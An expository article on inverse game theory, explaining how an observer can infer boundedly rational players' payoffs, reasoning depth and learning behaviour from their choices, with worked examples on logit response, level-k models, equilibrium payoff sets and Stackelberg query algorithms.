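# Learning about boundedly rational players from their observed choices

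## The inference problem and the standard models of imperfect players

Inverse game theory studies what an outsider can learn about the players of a game from their actions, whereas ordinary game theory predicts those actions from what the players want. An online shop, for example, sees which prices make customers buy and wants to learn what the goods are worth to them. A security agency sees how attackers respond to different patrols and wants to learn what the attackers are after. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses both examples, along with a policymaker who watches markets react to an announcement.

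A choice reflects both what a player wants and how well the player pursues it. A player who takes the seemingly worse of two options may prefer it, may have slipped, may have misjudged what the others would do, or may still be learning the game. An observer can infer very little about what the player wants without assuming something about which of these explanations applies. Economists use the term bounded rationality for any systematic or random departure from always choosing the action with the highest expected payoff given correct beliefs. The literature has a handful of standard models of bounded rationality, and they lead to quite different inferences from the same data.

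### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of some players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. With two players the payoffs fit into a table, the payoff matrix. Here is one player's half of a small game:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
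|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 1 | 0 |
| Player chooses B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Suppose the opponent plays Left 60% of the time and Right 40%. Then A has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and B has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. The player's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the opponent does, is A. The margin is only 0.1, and B would be the better choice if the opponent played Left less than 8/15 (about 53%) of the time.

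Suppose the game is zero-sum, so the opponent loses whatever the player gains. An opponent facing someone who always picks A would then do better to play Right every time than to keep mixing 60/40. A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player is best responding to the others. In the only equilibrium of this zero-sum game, the opponent plays Left with probability 8/15 and the player chooses A with probability 1/3. Each is then indifferent between their two actions, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

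In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and a follower sees it and then responds. A defender who announces patrol frequencies and a platform that posts prices are both leaders. The 60/40 example is a Stackelberg game if the opponent has committed to the mix and the player knows it. This reading is convenient because it fixes the player's beliefs, leaving only the quality of the response to infer.

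Nash equilibrium assumes that players best respond to their beliefs about one another and that those beliefs are correct. *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) separates these two assumptions. Most models of imperfect play drop one and keep the other.

### What an observer may want to know

The players' strategies are the easiest thing to infer. An observer who sees enough moves can estimate a player's 60/40 mix of two moves by counting, without a theory of behaviour. Payoffs are harder to infer because the observer never sees them. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, point out that a payoff matrix of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium, since it makes players indifferent among all their actions.

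Other targets of inference concern how the players reason and how they relate to one another. Depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "what will they think that I think" a player takes before choosing. A network of influence shows whose actions affect whose payoffs. For example, a household's choice of phone may depend on what its friends own and hardly at all on what strangers own. A coalition structure is the division of players into groups that secretly act to maximise the sum of their members' payoffs. Imperfect play makes coalitions particularly hard to infer, because when a player accepts a loss, the observer has to decide whether it was a mistake or a favour to a hidden partner.

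An observer may be unable to learn one of these targets because there are too few observations or because the observations are of the wrong kind. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with separating these two problems in 1949. Koopmans assumed that the observer knows the exact probability distribution that generates the data, which no finite sample could reveal, and then asked whether the unknown quantity follows from it. If it does, the quantity is identifiable.

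Observed choices often reveal a player's payoffs only in part. Suppose a perfect best responder faces the 60/40 opponent and chooses A ten thousand times. An observer who does not know the player's payoffs learns that A's average payoff against this mix is at least as high as B's. Ten thousand more choices of A would add nothing. Manski calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its conceivable values but leave more than one possible. Narrowing the remaining values requires better data or stronger assumptions, not more data of the same kind. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

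The other obstacle is sample complexity, the number of observations the observer needs to learn the unknown to a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Estimating the opponent's 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% probability, takes about 370 observed moves. Estimating it to within one point takes about 9,200, because the error of a frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. When the target is a set of candidate payoffs, the observer needs a way to measure the distance between sets. Barbara and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. Their learner has to come within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ.

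What an observer can learn depends as much on how the observations arise as on how many there are. In Barbara and colleagues' work, the observer passively records the moves of two players who keep playing the same equilibrium of an unknown game. In Wu and colleagues' work, the observer is the leader, who commits to one mixed strategy, watches the follower respond, and then tries another. Such experiments change what is identifiable. For example, if a perfect best responder chooses A against a 60/40 opponent and B against a 50/50 one, the player's point of indifference must lie between those two mixes. An observer who only saw play at 60/40 could not learn this about the player's payoffs, however long they watched.

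### Near-best play and trembles

The weakest of the usual assumptions is that players do nearly as well as they could. An action a is an ε-approximate best response if

u(a) ≥ max u − ε,

where u is expected payoff and the maximum runs over all the player's actions. An approximate equilibrium is a profile in which no player could gain more than a stated small amount by changing strategy alone. In the running example B costs the player exactly 0.1. A player content to be within 0.1 of the best may therefore choose A always, B always, or any mixture in any order. Tightening the tolerance to 0.05, as an average over the mixture, would force A at least half the time.

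This model sets limits on behaviour without attaching probabilities to it, which is useful for theorems about sets of possible payoffs but makes it close to useless for prediction. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, do not use it because every game has infinitely many approximate equilibria and there is no practical way of choosing among them. It can still be used in estimation to measure how well candidate payoffs fit observed play. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, add up what all the players could have gained by deviating from an observed profile, and look for the payoffs that make the total small. In their simulated market of competing firms, this method stayed accurate on noisy data, while an older method that relies on the conditions for an exact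 equilibrium gave degenerate estimates.

A tremble is an error that occurs at a fixed rate, whatever it costs the player. With n actions, a unique best response and a probability η of picking at random,

P(best action) = 1 − η + η/n.

A player who picks at random 10% of the time thus plays A 95% of the time, since half of the random picks land on A anyway. (Some models define the error as always landing on a wrong action. Then a 10% error rate means A 90% of the time, and published error rates need reading with that in mind.)

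Trembles, or small chances of error, entered game theory as a thought experiment. In the 1960s and 1970s, Reinhard Selten used them to discard fragile equilibria. He kept only those that survive a small chance of error by the opponents, and then let that chance shrink to zero. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) traces how the idea was applied to data in the 1990s, when experimenters such as David Harless and Colin Camerer began to estimate error rates from subjects' choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten sets of experimental data, covering 142 games, and found that in 82% of the games every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to something that a subject had done. A model that assigns zero probability to observed choices cannot be fitted to them, and adding a small amount of randomness solves this problem.

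In a tremble model, the probability of a mistake does not depend on how much worse the mistaken choice is. The player in the example would choose A 95% of the time whether A was better by 0.001, 0.1 or 0.7.

### Logit choice and quantal response equilibrium

Psychologists had a better description of mistakes before game theorists did. A person asked which of two lights is brighter seldom errs when the difference is large, and comes close to tossing a coin as the difference disappears. Duncan Luce's work of 1959 belongs to this tradition. In a game, expected payoff takes the place of brightness. Quantal response is choice in which better actions are more likely but not certain, and the usual form is the logit:

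P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions a′. The rationality parameter λ measures sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response.

With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on λ and the payoff gap. The gap in the example is 0.1, so the odds of A over B are exp(λ × 0.1). At λ = 8 that is exp(0.8), or about 2.2 to 1, and the player chooses A about 69% of the time. Wu and colleagues gather estimates of λ from human experiments, which range from about 4 to 16 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Those values would put A's share between 60% and 83%. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant changes the predicted choices unless λ shrinks to match, so λ = 8 with payoffs in dollars is λ = 0.08 with payoffs in cents. Comparing λ across studies makes sense only after putting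 the payoffs on one scale.

The logit formula has an equivalent reading that turns the noisy chooser into a perfect maximiser of something the observer cannot see. Add to each expected payoff a private disturbance, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) and scaled by 1/λ, and let the player take whichever total is largest. The player picks A if

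u(A) − u(B) > (ε(B) − ε(A)) / λ,

where the ε's are the unscaled disturbances. The difference of two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of this event is 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u(A) − u(B)))), the logit formula again. For the observer it matters a good deal what the disturbance stands for. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, allow it to be an error in the player's calculation or some part of the player's tastes that the analyst left out. The choice probabilities are identical, but in one case the player who picks B has made a mistake and in the other has not.

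If a logit player has m actions and the best one's payoff is at least γ higher than any other's, the probability of not choosing it is at most (m − 1)/(m − 1 + exp(γλ)), as *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* (2012) sets out. In the example, the bound is exact and equals 31%. An analyst who needs only an upper bound on the error rate can therefore treat logit players as tremblers.

So far the opponent's mix has been fixed. When everyone is noisy, each player's expected payoffs depend on everyone else's noise. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, accounted for this by defining a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a profile in which every player quantal-responds to the others' actual choice probabilities. A QRE always exists, and the logit version approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

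Take the zero-sum version of the running game and give both sides λ = 8. The player's probability p of choosing A and the opponent's probability q of playing Left must satisfy two equations together:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−8(1.5q − 0.8))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−8(0.5 − 1.5p))).

The solution is p ≈ 0.34 and q ≈ 0.48, compared with 0.33 and 0.53 in the Nash equilibrium. The player's behaviour barely changes, but the opponent's shifts by five percentage points, which is hard to guess without solving the equations. In some games the feedback is much stronger. Goeree and colleagues cite versions of the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two people name claims and the lower claim earns a bonus. In these versions, the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the range of claims, while the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability at the top.

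Critics object that QRE keeps the assumption of correct beliefs. The equations above have no closed-form solution, and Goeree and Louis find it odd to suppose that people too error-prone to pick the better of two actions nevertheless hold beliefs that solve such equations precisely. A defender can reply that players do not need to solve the equations if they learn from experience how often others choose each action, though that defence is weak for games people play once.

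In applied work the analyst usually knows the payoffs, assumes logit noise and picks the λ that makes the observed choices most likely. The noise assumption matters because QRE with freely chosen disturbances can fit any behaviour in any one game, as Haile and colleagues proved. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applies the method to language models, estimating λ from their moves in repeated games. Because it treats each round as a separate one-shot game, it does not compare its values with human ones.

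### Thinking a few steps ahead

Level-k models make the opposite trade. They keep best responses and drop correct beliefs. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in 1994 and Rosemarie Nagel in 1995 introduced the family to explain how people play a game they have not seen before. A level-0 player chooses non-strategically, usually at random, and each level-k player best responds to level k − 1:

a(k) = the best response to a(k − 1).

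In the running example, a level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent who plays 50/50. Against that mix, A has an expected payoff of 0.5 and B has 0.55, so the player always picks B. This is the best response to the player's belief, but the belief is wrong. An observer who knew the real mix was 60/40 might therefore call the choice a mistake.

Predicting play above level 1 requires knowing the opponent's payoffs. In the zero-sum version, a level-1 opponent expects A and B equally often and plays Right. A level-2 player responds to Right with B, the same action a level-1 player chooses. Level-3 and level-4 players both choose A. An observer who sees a single B therefore cannot tell whether the player is level 1, level 2, or a level-0 player who happened to choose B.

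Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, turn this observation into the design rule that a game can reveal depth up to K only if levels 0 through K all choose different actions. A bargaining game from earlier research on language models breaks this rule in its simplest form. Two players each claim a bundle from a common pool and get nothing if the claims overlap. The best reply to any claim is to ask for the rest, and the best reply to that is the original claim, so levels 0 and 2 make the same claim. Zhang and Sarkar's own game seats five players in a ring. Each names a number from 1 to 20 and earns one bonus for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and a smaller one for naming exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. If level 0 names 20, the successive levels name 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. An observer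 can then infer any depth from 0 to 9 from a single choice, provided that level 0 does name 20 and the player makes no mistake.

An observer who cannot redesign the game can collect more data than the players' actions. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) collects players' stated beliefs about their opponents along with their strategies, on the grounds that strategies alone do not clearly distinguish one level from another, or level-k reasoning from other behaviour.

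Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what the higher types believe. In a cognitive hierarchy each player best responds to a mixture of all lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of players who take h steps, a k-step player believes that the share is

g(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)) for h < k,

and zero for everyone at k or above. The player gets the relative numbers of shallower thinkers right and overlooks the possibility that anybody thinks as hard. Camerer and colleagues took f to be a Poisson distribution, f(k) = exp(−τ)·τᵏ/k!, which has a single parameter τ, the average number of steps. Their reason was that each extra step strains working memory, so the ratio of k-step to (k − 1)-step thinkers should fall as k rises. They suggested τ = 1.5 as a working value, roughly double what Wright and Leyton-Brown later estimated.

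The beauty contest game shows how the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models differ. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random players average 50, so a level-1 player names about 33 in both models. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to name 33, and so names about 22. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, 2-step players expect 40% of the others to play randomly and 60% to name 33, so they expect an average of 40 and name about 27. In the unique Nash equilibrium, everyone names 0.

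A player's level is not a safe measure of ability, because a low level may reflect a poor opinion of the opponent. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) shows that a player with unlimited reasoning ability who believes that the others all belong to lower types will, in almost every game, choose exactly what the cognitive hierarchy predicts.

Stahl and Wilson combined limited depth with noisy choice in their original 1994 model. Wright and Leyton-Brown call this combination quantal level-k, and they developed a simpler model, the quantal cognitive hierarchy, in which each type gives a logit response to the mixture of types below it. With Poisson levels and one λ for everybody, it has two parameters. In the running example, a level-1 player with λ = 8 sees B ahead by 0.05 and so chooses A about 40% of the time. Replacing fixed-rate errors with logit errors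 also helps identify players' levels. In plain level-k with random errors, a level-1 player's slip looks the same as a level-0 player's choice, and Wright and Leyton-Brown could place the share of level-0 players only between 1% and 42%.

The behavior of level-0 players is itself an assumption, and *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) replaces uniform randomness with richer accounts of what a non-strategic person would do. Cognitive hierarchy models also overlap with QRE. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) lets λ differ between players who underestimate one another's λ, and obtains the cognitive hierarchy as a special case.

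### Players who adjust as they go

All the models above describe one-shot choices. When an observer watches a sequence of moves, their order is informative, and the model has to specify what players respond to. A myopic player responds to current or recent play without considering how the response affects later play.

The standard noisy version of best-response dynamics is logit dynamics, which *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) credits to Lawrence Blume's work of the 1990s. At each step, a randomly chosen player observes the others' current actions and draws a new action from the logit formula, while everyone else's action stays the same. Variants in which several players revise at once can behave differently, so an observer who fits the model should know whether the players in the data revised one at a time or several at once.

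A myopic player, who responds to the opponent's latest action, behaves quite differently from a player who responds to the opponent's probabilities, even with the same λ. Suppose the opponent draws Left with probability 60% and Right with probability 40%, independently each round, and the player revises after seeing each draw. After Left, the player compares 1 with 0.3 and, at λ = 8, chooses A with probability 99.6%. After Right, the player compares 0 with 0.8 and chooses A with probability about 0.2%. Over a long run the player chooses A about 60% of the time, matching the opponent's frequency of Left, whereas a logit player who knew the mix would choose it 69% of the time. The sequence of choices quickly identifies the myopic player, who almost always chooses A after Left and B after Right.

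Over time, logit dynamics settles into a stationary distribution, a fixed long-run frequency for each combination of actions. In a potential game, there is a single function Φ of all players' actions such that when one player changes action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Each combination s then occurs in the long run with probability proportional to exp(λΦ(s)), which *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) identifies with the Gibbs measure of statistical physics. Whether an observer with only a snapshot of play can safely treat it as a draw from the stationary distribution depends on how long the players have been playing. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) notes that the time needed to get close to this distribution can range from linear to exponential.

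A no-regret player takes a longer view. This is a learning player whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Over T rounds, with the player choosing a(t) and the opponent b(t), play has regret of at most ε if, for every fixed action a′,

(1/T) Σ u(a(t), b(t)) ≥ (1/T) Σ u(a′, b(t)) − ε.

Several simple algorithms drive ε towards zero. Hedge, for example, keeps a weight on each action and raises the weights of those that would have done well. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) used only the inequality, without assuming a particular algorithm, to estimate how much advertisers in online auctions think a click is worth. They wanted an assumption weaker than equilibrium because these auctions change constantly and bidders keep trying new bids. When play is stable, having no regret is the same as the Nash condition, so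 their assumption relaxes equilibrium.

Against the 60/40 opponent, the best fixed action is A, and each round of B yields 0.1 less on average. A player with a regret of 0.02 can therefore have played B in up to a fifth of the rounds, whether bunched at the start or scattered throughout. As regret goes to zero, the share of rounds played on A must approach 100%. The myopic player at λ = 8 never reaches that share because it mirrors the opponent, which leaves a regret of about 0.04 however long the game lasts.

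### One frequency, several explanations

Suppose an observer knows the payoffs and the 60/40 mix, and records A in 69% of a very long run of choices. The table shows what each model predicts and how an observer using that model would interpret the 69%.

| Model of the player | Predicted share of A | Inference from a share of 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 100% | Ruled out |
| Within 0.1 of the best | Anything from 0% to 100% | The player gives up 0.031 a round on average |
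| Trembles, 10% random picks | 95% | The player picks at random 62% of the time |
| Logit response to the mix, λ = 8 | 69% | λ is 8 |
| Level 1, expecting 50/50 | 0% | Ruled out without errors or other levels |
| Quantal level 1, λ = 8 | 40% | Ruled out at any λ, since A's share never exceeds half |
| Myopic logit response, λ = 8 | 60% | Ruled out at any λ, since A's share never exceeds 60% |
| No-regret learning | Tends to 100% | Regret is still 0.031, so learning is unfinished |

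If the payoffs are unknown, the same 69% implies different things about them under different models. Under logit choice, A is better than B by 0.1 if λ = 8, by 0.2 if λ = 4, and by 0.05 if λ = 16. A tremble model implies only that A is better, not by how much. For a quantal level-1 player with λ = 8, the gap is again 0.1, but this is the gap against an imagined opponent who plays 50/50, and B might be the better action against the real one.

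## What perfectly or nearly rational play reveals

If the players make no mistakes, every action they take is a best response, and each best response limits what their payoffs can be. These limits are looser than one might expect, even for an observer who knows the players' strategies exactly.

### The payoffs that fit an equilibrium

In a two-player game, let x(i) be the probability that the first player takes action i and y(j) the probability that the second takes action j. Call their payoffs u₁(i,j) and u₂(i,j). The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching to any single action k:

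Σ x(i)·y(j)·u₁(i,j) ≥ Σ y(j)·u₁(k,j) for every action k of the first player,

Σ x(i)·y(j)·u₂(i,j) ≥ Σ x(i)·u₂(i,k) for every action k of the second player.

If the observer knows x and y, these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown payoffs. The payoffs that satisfy all of them form the feasible payoff set. The left side of each line is an average of the expected payoffs of the actions the player uses, and an average can equal its largest component only if all the components are equal. So every action that a player uses must have the same expected payoff, and no unused action can have a higher one.

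In the equilibrium of the zero-sum running example, the opponent plays Left with probability 8/15 and the player chooses A with probability 1/3. Let d(L) be the amount by which A beats B against Left, and d(R) the amount by which A beats B against Right. The player uses both actions, so

(8/15)·d(L) + (7/15)·d(R) = 0.

The true values, 0.7 and −0.8, satisfy this equation, but so do the pairs 0.07 and −0.08, −0.7 and 0.8, and 0 and 0. The observer learns the ratio of the two differences, provided they are not both zero, but not their size or whether A is the better reply to Left. The observer also cannot learn the payoff levels, because adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs against one opposing action leaves the player's behaviour unchanged, as Wu and colleagues prove for followers in Stackelberg games.

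An observer who knows that the game is zero-sum can learn more, because the opponent's indifference then restricts the same four numbers. The only matrices left have the form c + k·M, where M is the true matrix and c and k are any constants, so the observer has recovered the game up to an added constant, a scale and a sign. These matrices include the all-zero matrix (c = k = 0), which fits every equilibrium.

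Observers learn even less about the payoffs of actions that a player never uses. Wu and colleagues give an example in which one of the follower's actions always pays 1 and the other always pays 0.9. A rational follower never takes the inferior action, whether it pays 0.9 or 0.1, so its choices don't reveal the size of the gap. The gap can matter a great deal to the leader, whose best commitment against a rational follower yields −99 if the follower takes the inferior action. A noisy follower would sometimes take that action, and how often it did so would reveal the gap.

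### Estimating the set from observed moves

An observer normally has a record of moves but not the probabilities behind them. Barbara and colleagues analyse a simple method that counts how often each player took each action and returns every pair of payoff matrices for which those frequencies form an equilibrium. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the distance between two matrices is the largest difference between corresponding entries. The Hausdorff distance then measures how far the estimated set is from the true one.

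When players follow an exact equilibrium, no method can reliably learn the feasible set in every case from a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the opponent always plays Left, and let a and b be the player's payoffs from A and B against it. If the player always chooses A, the feasible set contains all pairs with a ≥ b. If the player instead chooses B with probability 1/1000 in each round, the player must be indifferent, so the set contains only pairs with a = b. After 1,000 rounds, there is still a 37% chance that this second player has never chosen B. Yet the two sets are far apart, since the pair a = 1, b = −1 is in the first set and the nearest pair in the second is a = b = 0, at a distance of 1. The probability of B could be smaller still, so the same problem can arise for any fixed number of rounds.

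Barbara and colleagues get around this by assuming that every action in use has at least some known probability π. With n actions per player, the number of observations needed in the worst case is then of the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this rate. The term containing π is the time it takes to see every action in use. The term containing ε² is the cost of estimating the frequencies. Once the observer knows which actions are in use, the error in the set is at most four times the summed errors in the two players' frequencies.

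### What slack does

For approximate equilibria, one subtracts a slack α from the right side of each inequality. A player who always chooses A against Left now reveals only that a − b ≥ −α. For a player who chooses B with probability π, the condition is

−α/(1 − π) ≤ a − b ≤ α/π.

Payoffs between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so the upper limit has no effect if π is below α/2. With α = 0.2, the difference can be anything from −0.2002 to 2 if the player chooses B once in a thousand rounds, and anything from −0.2 to 2 if the player never chooses B. The two sets are now almost identical, so missing a rare action does little harm.

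The required number of observations becomes finite without any assumption about minimum probabilities. For small ε it is of the order of

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α),

which Barbara and colleagues prove is the best possible rate. Cutting the slack to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of observations by ten.

The factor 1/α comes from actions with probabilities near α/2, where the upper limit starts to bind. For example, when α = 0.1, A may be better than B by as much as 2 if the player chooses B 5% of the time, but by at most 1.54 if the player chooses B 6.5% of the time. An observer who wants to learn the set to within 0.1 has to tell these two frequencies apart. In general, the observer must detect a difference in frequency proportional to εα. Because the action is rare, the variance of a single observation is proportional to α. The number of observations needed is proportional to the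 variance divided by the square of the difference, which is α/(εα)² = 1/(ε²α). Ignoring the low variance of rare events would give a cruder estimate of 1/(ε²α²).

Slack also makes the set larger. Consider again the player who chooses A 69% of the time against a 60/40 opponent, when A is in fact better by 0.1. An observer who insists on exact best responses concludes that the two actions are equally good, which is false. With slack, A's advantage g must satisfy

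−α/0.69 ≤ g ≤ α/0.31.

At α = 0.03 this allows values from −0.043 to 0.097, and the true value is still just outside that range. At α = 0.05 the range is −0.072 to 0.161, which includes the true value but also allows for B being the better action.

The observer has to choose α as an input to the method, because the moves alone cannot determine it. Any play is an exact equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are all zero, so it is consistent with α = 0. An observer with outside reasons to think the players are precise can still benefit from a positive α. Barbara and colleagues note that the set for a positive α also contains the true payoffs of exact players, and that the observer can learn this set without assuming a minimum probability.

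### Finding payoffs, and predicting without them

With many players, even writing down the payoffs is hard. Twenty players with two actions each have more than a million joint outcomes, and each player could value every one differently. If each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of three neighbours, 16 numbers are enough to describe it. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, study games that can be described compactly in this way, including road networks in which drivers slow one another down.

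If the observer knows the structure of such a game, a linear program can find, in polynomial time, payoffs that fit an equilibrium. The method also covers correlated equilibria, in which a signal such as a traffic light coordinates the players and none of them gains by disobeying it. Computing a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs is believed to be intractable even with two players, so explaining an equilibrium is easier than finding one. To rule out payoffs that are all zero, Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the numbers that describe each player's payoffs to sum to one, although constant payoffs can still pass that test in some games. Watching the same players in several games, such as a road network with different roads closed on different days, adds inequalities that the payoffs must satisfy.

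If the observer must also work out who affects whom, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The proof reduces 3-SAT, which asks whether a logical formula made of three-term clauses can be true, to this problem. Each clause becomes a game in which one of three players has a link to a special player. Finding links and payoffs that fit all the observed equilibria then amounts to picking a true term in every clause without contradiction. This worst-case result about computing time holds even when the observer knows every equilibrium exactly.

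An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to settle on one set of payoffs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, work with regret, here the most that any player could gain on average by following a rule such as "whenever you would take the highway, take the back road instead". They assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights. Their predicted behaviour must have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible choice of weights. Whatever the players really care about, the prediction is then at least as close to equilibrium as what they did. (All-zero weights do no harm, since regret is zero on both sides.)

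Many predictions usually meet this condition. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, the most spread-out distribution allowed, because it has the smallest worst-case prediction error. With D possible deviations and K features, an observer needs about

(2/ε²) · log(2DK/δ)

observations to keep the excess regret within ε, measured relative to the scale of the payoffs. The number of joint outcomes, which grows exponentially with the number of players, does not appear.

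Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rush hour with seven drivers and four routes, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, and counting outcomes overtook it only after about 10,000. The learned weights also predicted play well in changed games. With a new highway added, the prediction error (log-loss) was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model, about 6.8 for uniform guessing and about 2.7 for the true distribution. The simulated drivers were playing an approximate correlated equilibrium and their payoffs were weighted sums of the features, so the test shows how efficient the method is when its assumptions hold, not how well it would predict real commuters.

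### Learning by committing to strategies

A leader in a Stackelberg game can choose what the follower responds to, and has good reason to learn the follower's payoffs. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, give this example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
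| Leader plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

When both players move at once, the leader plays U, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 2. A leader who commits to D induces the follower to play R and gets 3. Committing to an even mix of U and D makes the follower indifferent between L and R, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The best commitment is at the point where the follower's response changes, so the leader needs to know where that point is.

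In the running example, the opponent is the leader, and the player responds with A if the probability of Left is above 8/15 and with B if it is below. A leader who does not know this can find the boundary by binary search. The player responds with B when the leader plays Left with probability 0.5 and with A when the probability is 0.75, so the leader tries 0.625 next. Each query halves the remaining interval, and ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.001. A passive observer estimating a frequency needs four times as many observations to halve the error. The leader also learns which action is better on each side of the boundary, and so recovers the sign that equilibrium play did not reveal. The scale of the payoffs remains unknown, because multiplying them all by ten would not move the boundary.

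With m actions, the leader's possible mixes form a simplex: a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four. The follower's n actions divide it into at most n convex regions, one for each action that is ever a best response. If p(i) is the probability of the leader's action i, the boundary between the regions of follower actions j and k lies where

Σ p(i)·(u(i,j) − u(i,k)) = 0,

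with u now the follower's payoff. This equation describes a flat surface, so the leader can reconstruct it from a few points. A leader who knows all the regions can compute the best commitment with one linear program per region.

Letchford and colleagues proposed the first method for learning the regions in 2009. The leader tries random mixes until it has found every sizeable region. It then uses binary search between two mixes with different responses to find a point on a boundary. It surrounds that point with a tiny simplex and searches along lines between corners with different responses, which gives enough further points to determine the whole boundary. The leader repeats this until no two regions could still overlap. The method assumes that the follower is myopic or that a new follower arrives each round, since a far-sighted follower might give misleading responses to influence later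 commitments.

### Why the number of queries can explode

The method of Letchford and colleagues needs a number of queries of the order of

F·n·log n + m·n²·L,

where L is the number of bits of precision and 1/F is the smallest region's share of all mixes. The binary searches are cheap, but the random search for small regions may not be. Give the follower in the running example a third action, C, that always pays 0.534. C is the best response only if the probability of Left is between 0.532 and 0.534, so a random mix finds it about once in 500 tries. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, point out that F can grow exponentially with L even when the leader has only two actions.

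With two actions, the leader can find C reliably by binary search, which starts from 0 and 1 and lands inside C's interval on its ninth step. Peng and colleagues extended this search to larger games. Their algorithm first finds the boundaries between the follower actions it has already seen, then queries the corners of each region. If the follower gives the same response at every corner, convexity guarantees that this response is best throughout the region. If a response differs, the algorithm has found either a new action or an unfinished boundary. The number of queries is on the order of m·n²·L plus the number of corners, which is at most n times the binomial coefficient "m + n choose m". With ten follower actions, the limit on corners is 660 for a leader with two actions and about 1.8 million for a leader with ten.

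No algorithm can avoid the obstacle that the corners create. Peng and colleagues construct a game in which one follower action gives the leader a large payoff but is a best response only in a tiny region. That region lies close to the mix that spreads probability evenly over one particular half of the leader's actions. The leader does not know which half, or whether the region exists. The candidate regions do not overlap, so each query can rule out only one of them. With 20 leader actions there are 184,756 possible halves, and the number grows exponentially with m.

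Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found gaps in the positive half of this result. Peng and colleagues had assumed that ties break however the algorithm needs, that boundaries never coincide, that at most m of them (counting the faces of the simplex) meet at any point, and that no region is extremely small. Bacchiocchi and colleagues give a game that meets all these assumptions but on which the algorithm still fails. They also show that a binary search can take a number of queries exponential in L if it starts from a random mix with too many digits. Their own algorithm limits the digits and queries points just inside the corners, where ties do not interfere. It needs none of Peng and colleagues' assumptions, and its number of queries is polynomial whenever either player's number of actions is fixed. The number of queries still grows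 exponentially when both players' numbers of actions increase, as the lower bound requires.

Games with more structure can avoid it. In a security game, a defender spreads protection over n targets, and the attacker's payoff from a target depends only on how well that target is protected. To check one target's region, the defender gives that target the heaviest protection the region allows and removes all protection from targets the attacker has never chosen. If the attacker still chooses the same target, none of those unprotected targets can be a better choice anywhere in the region. Peng and colleagues show that one such query replaces the search through all the corners and reduces the total number of queries to the order of n³L.

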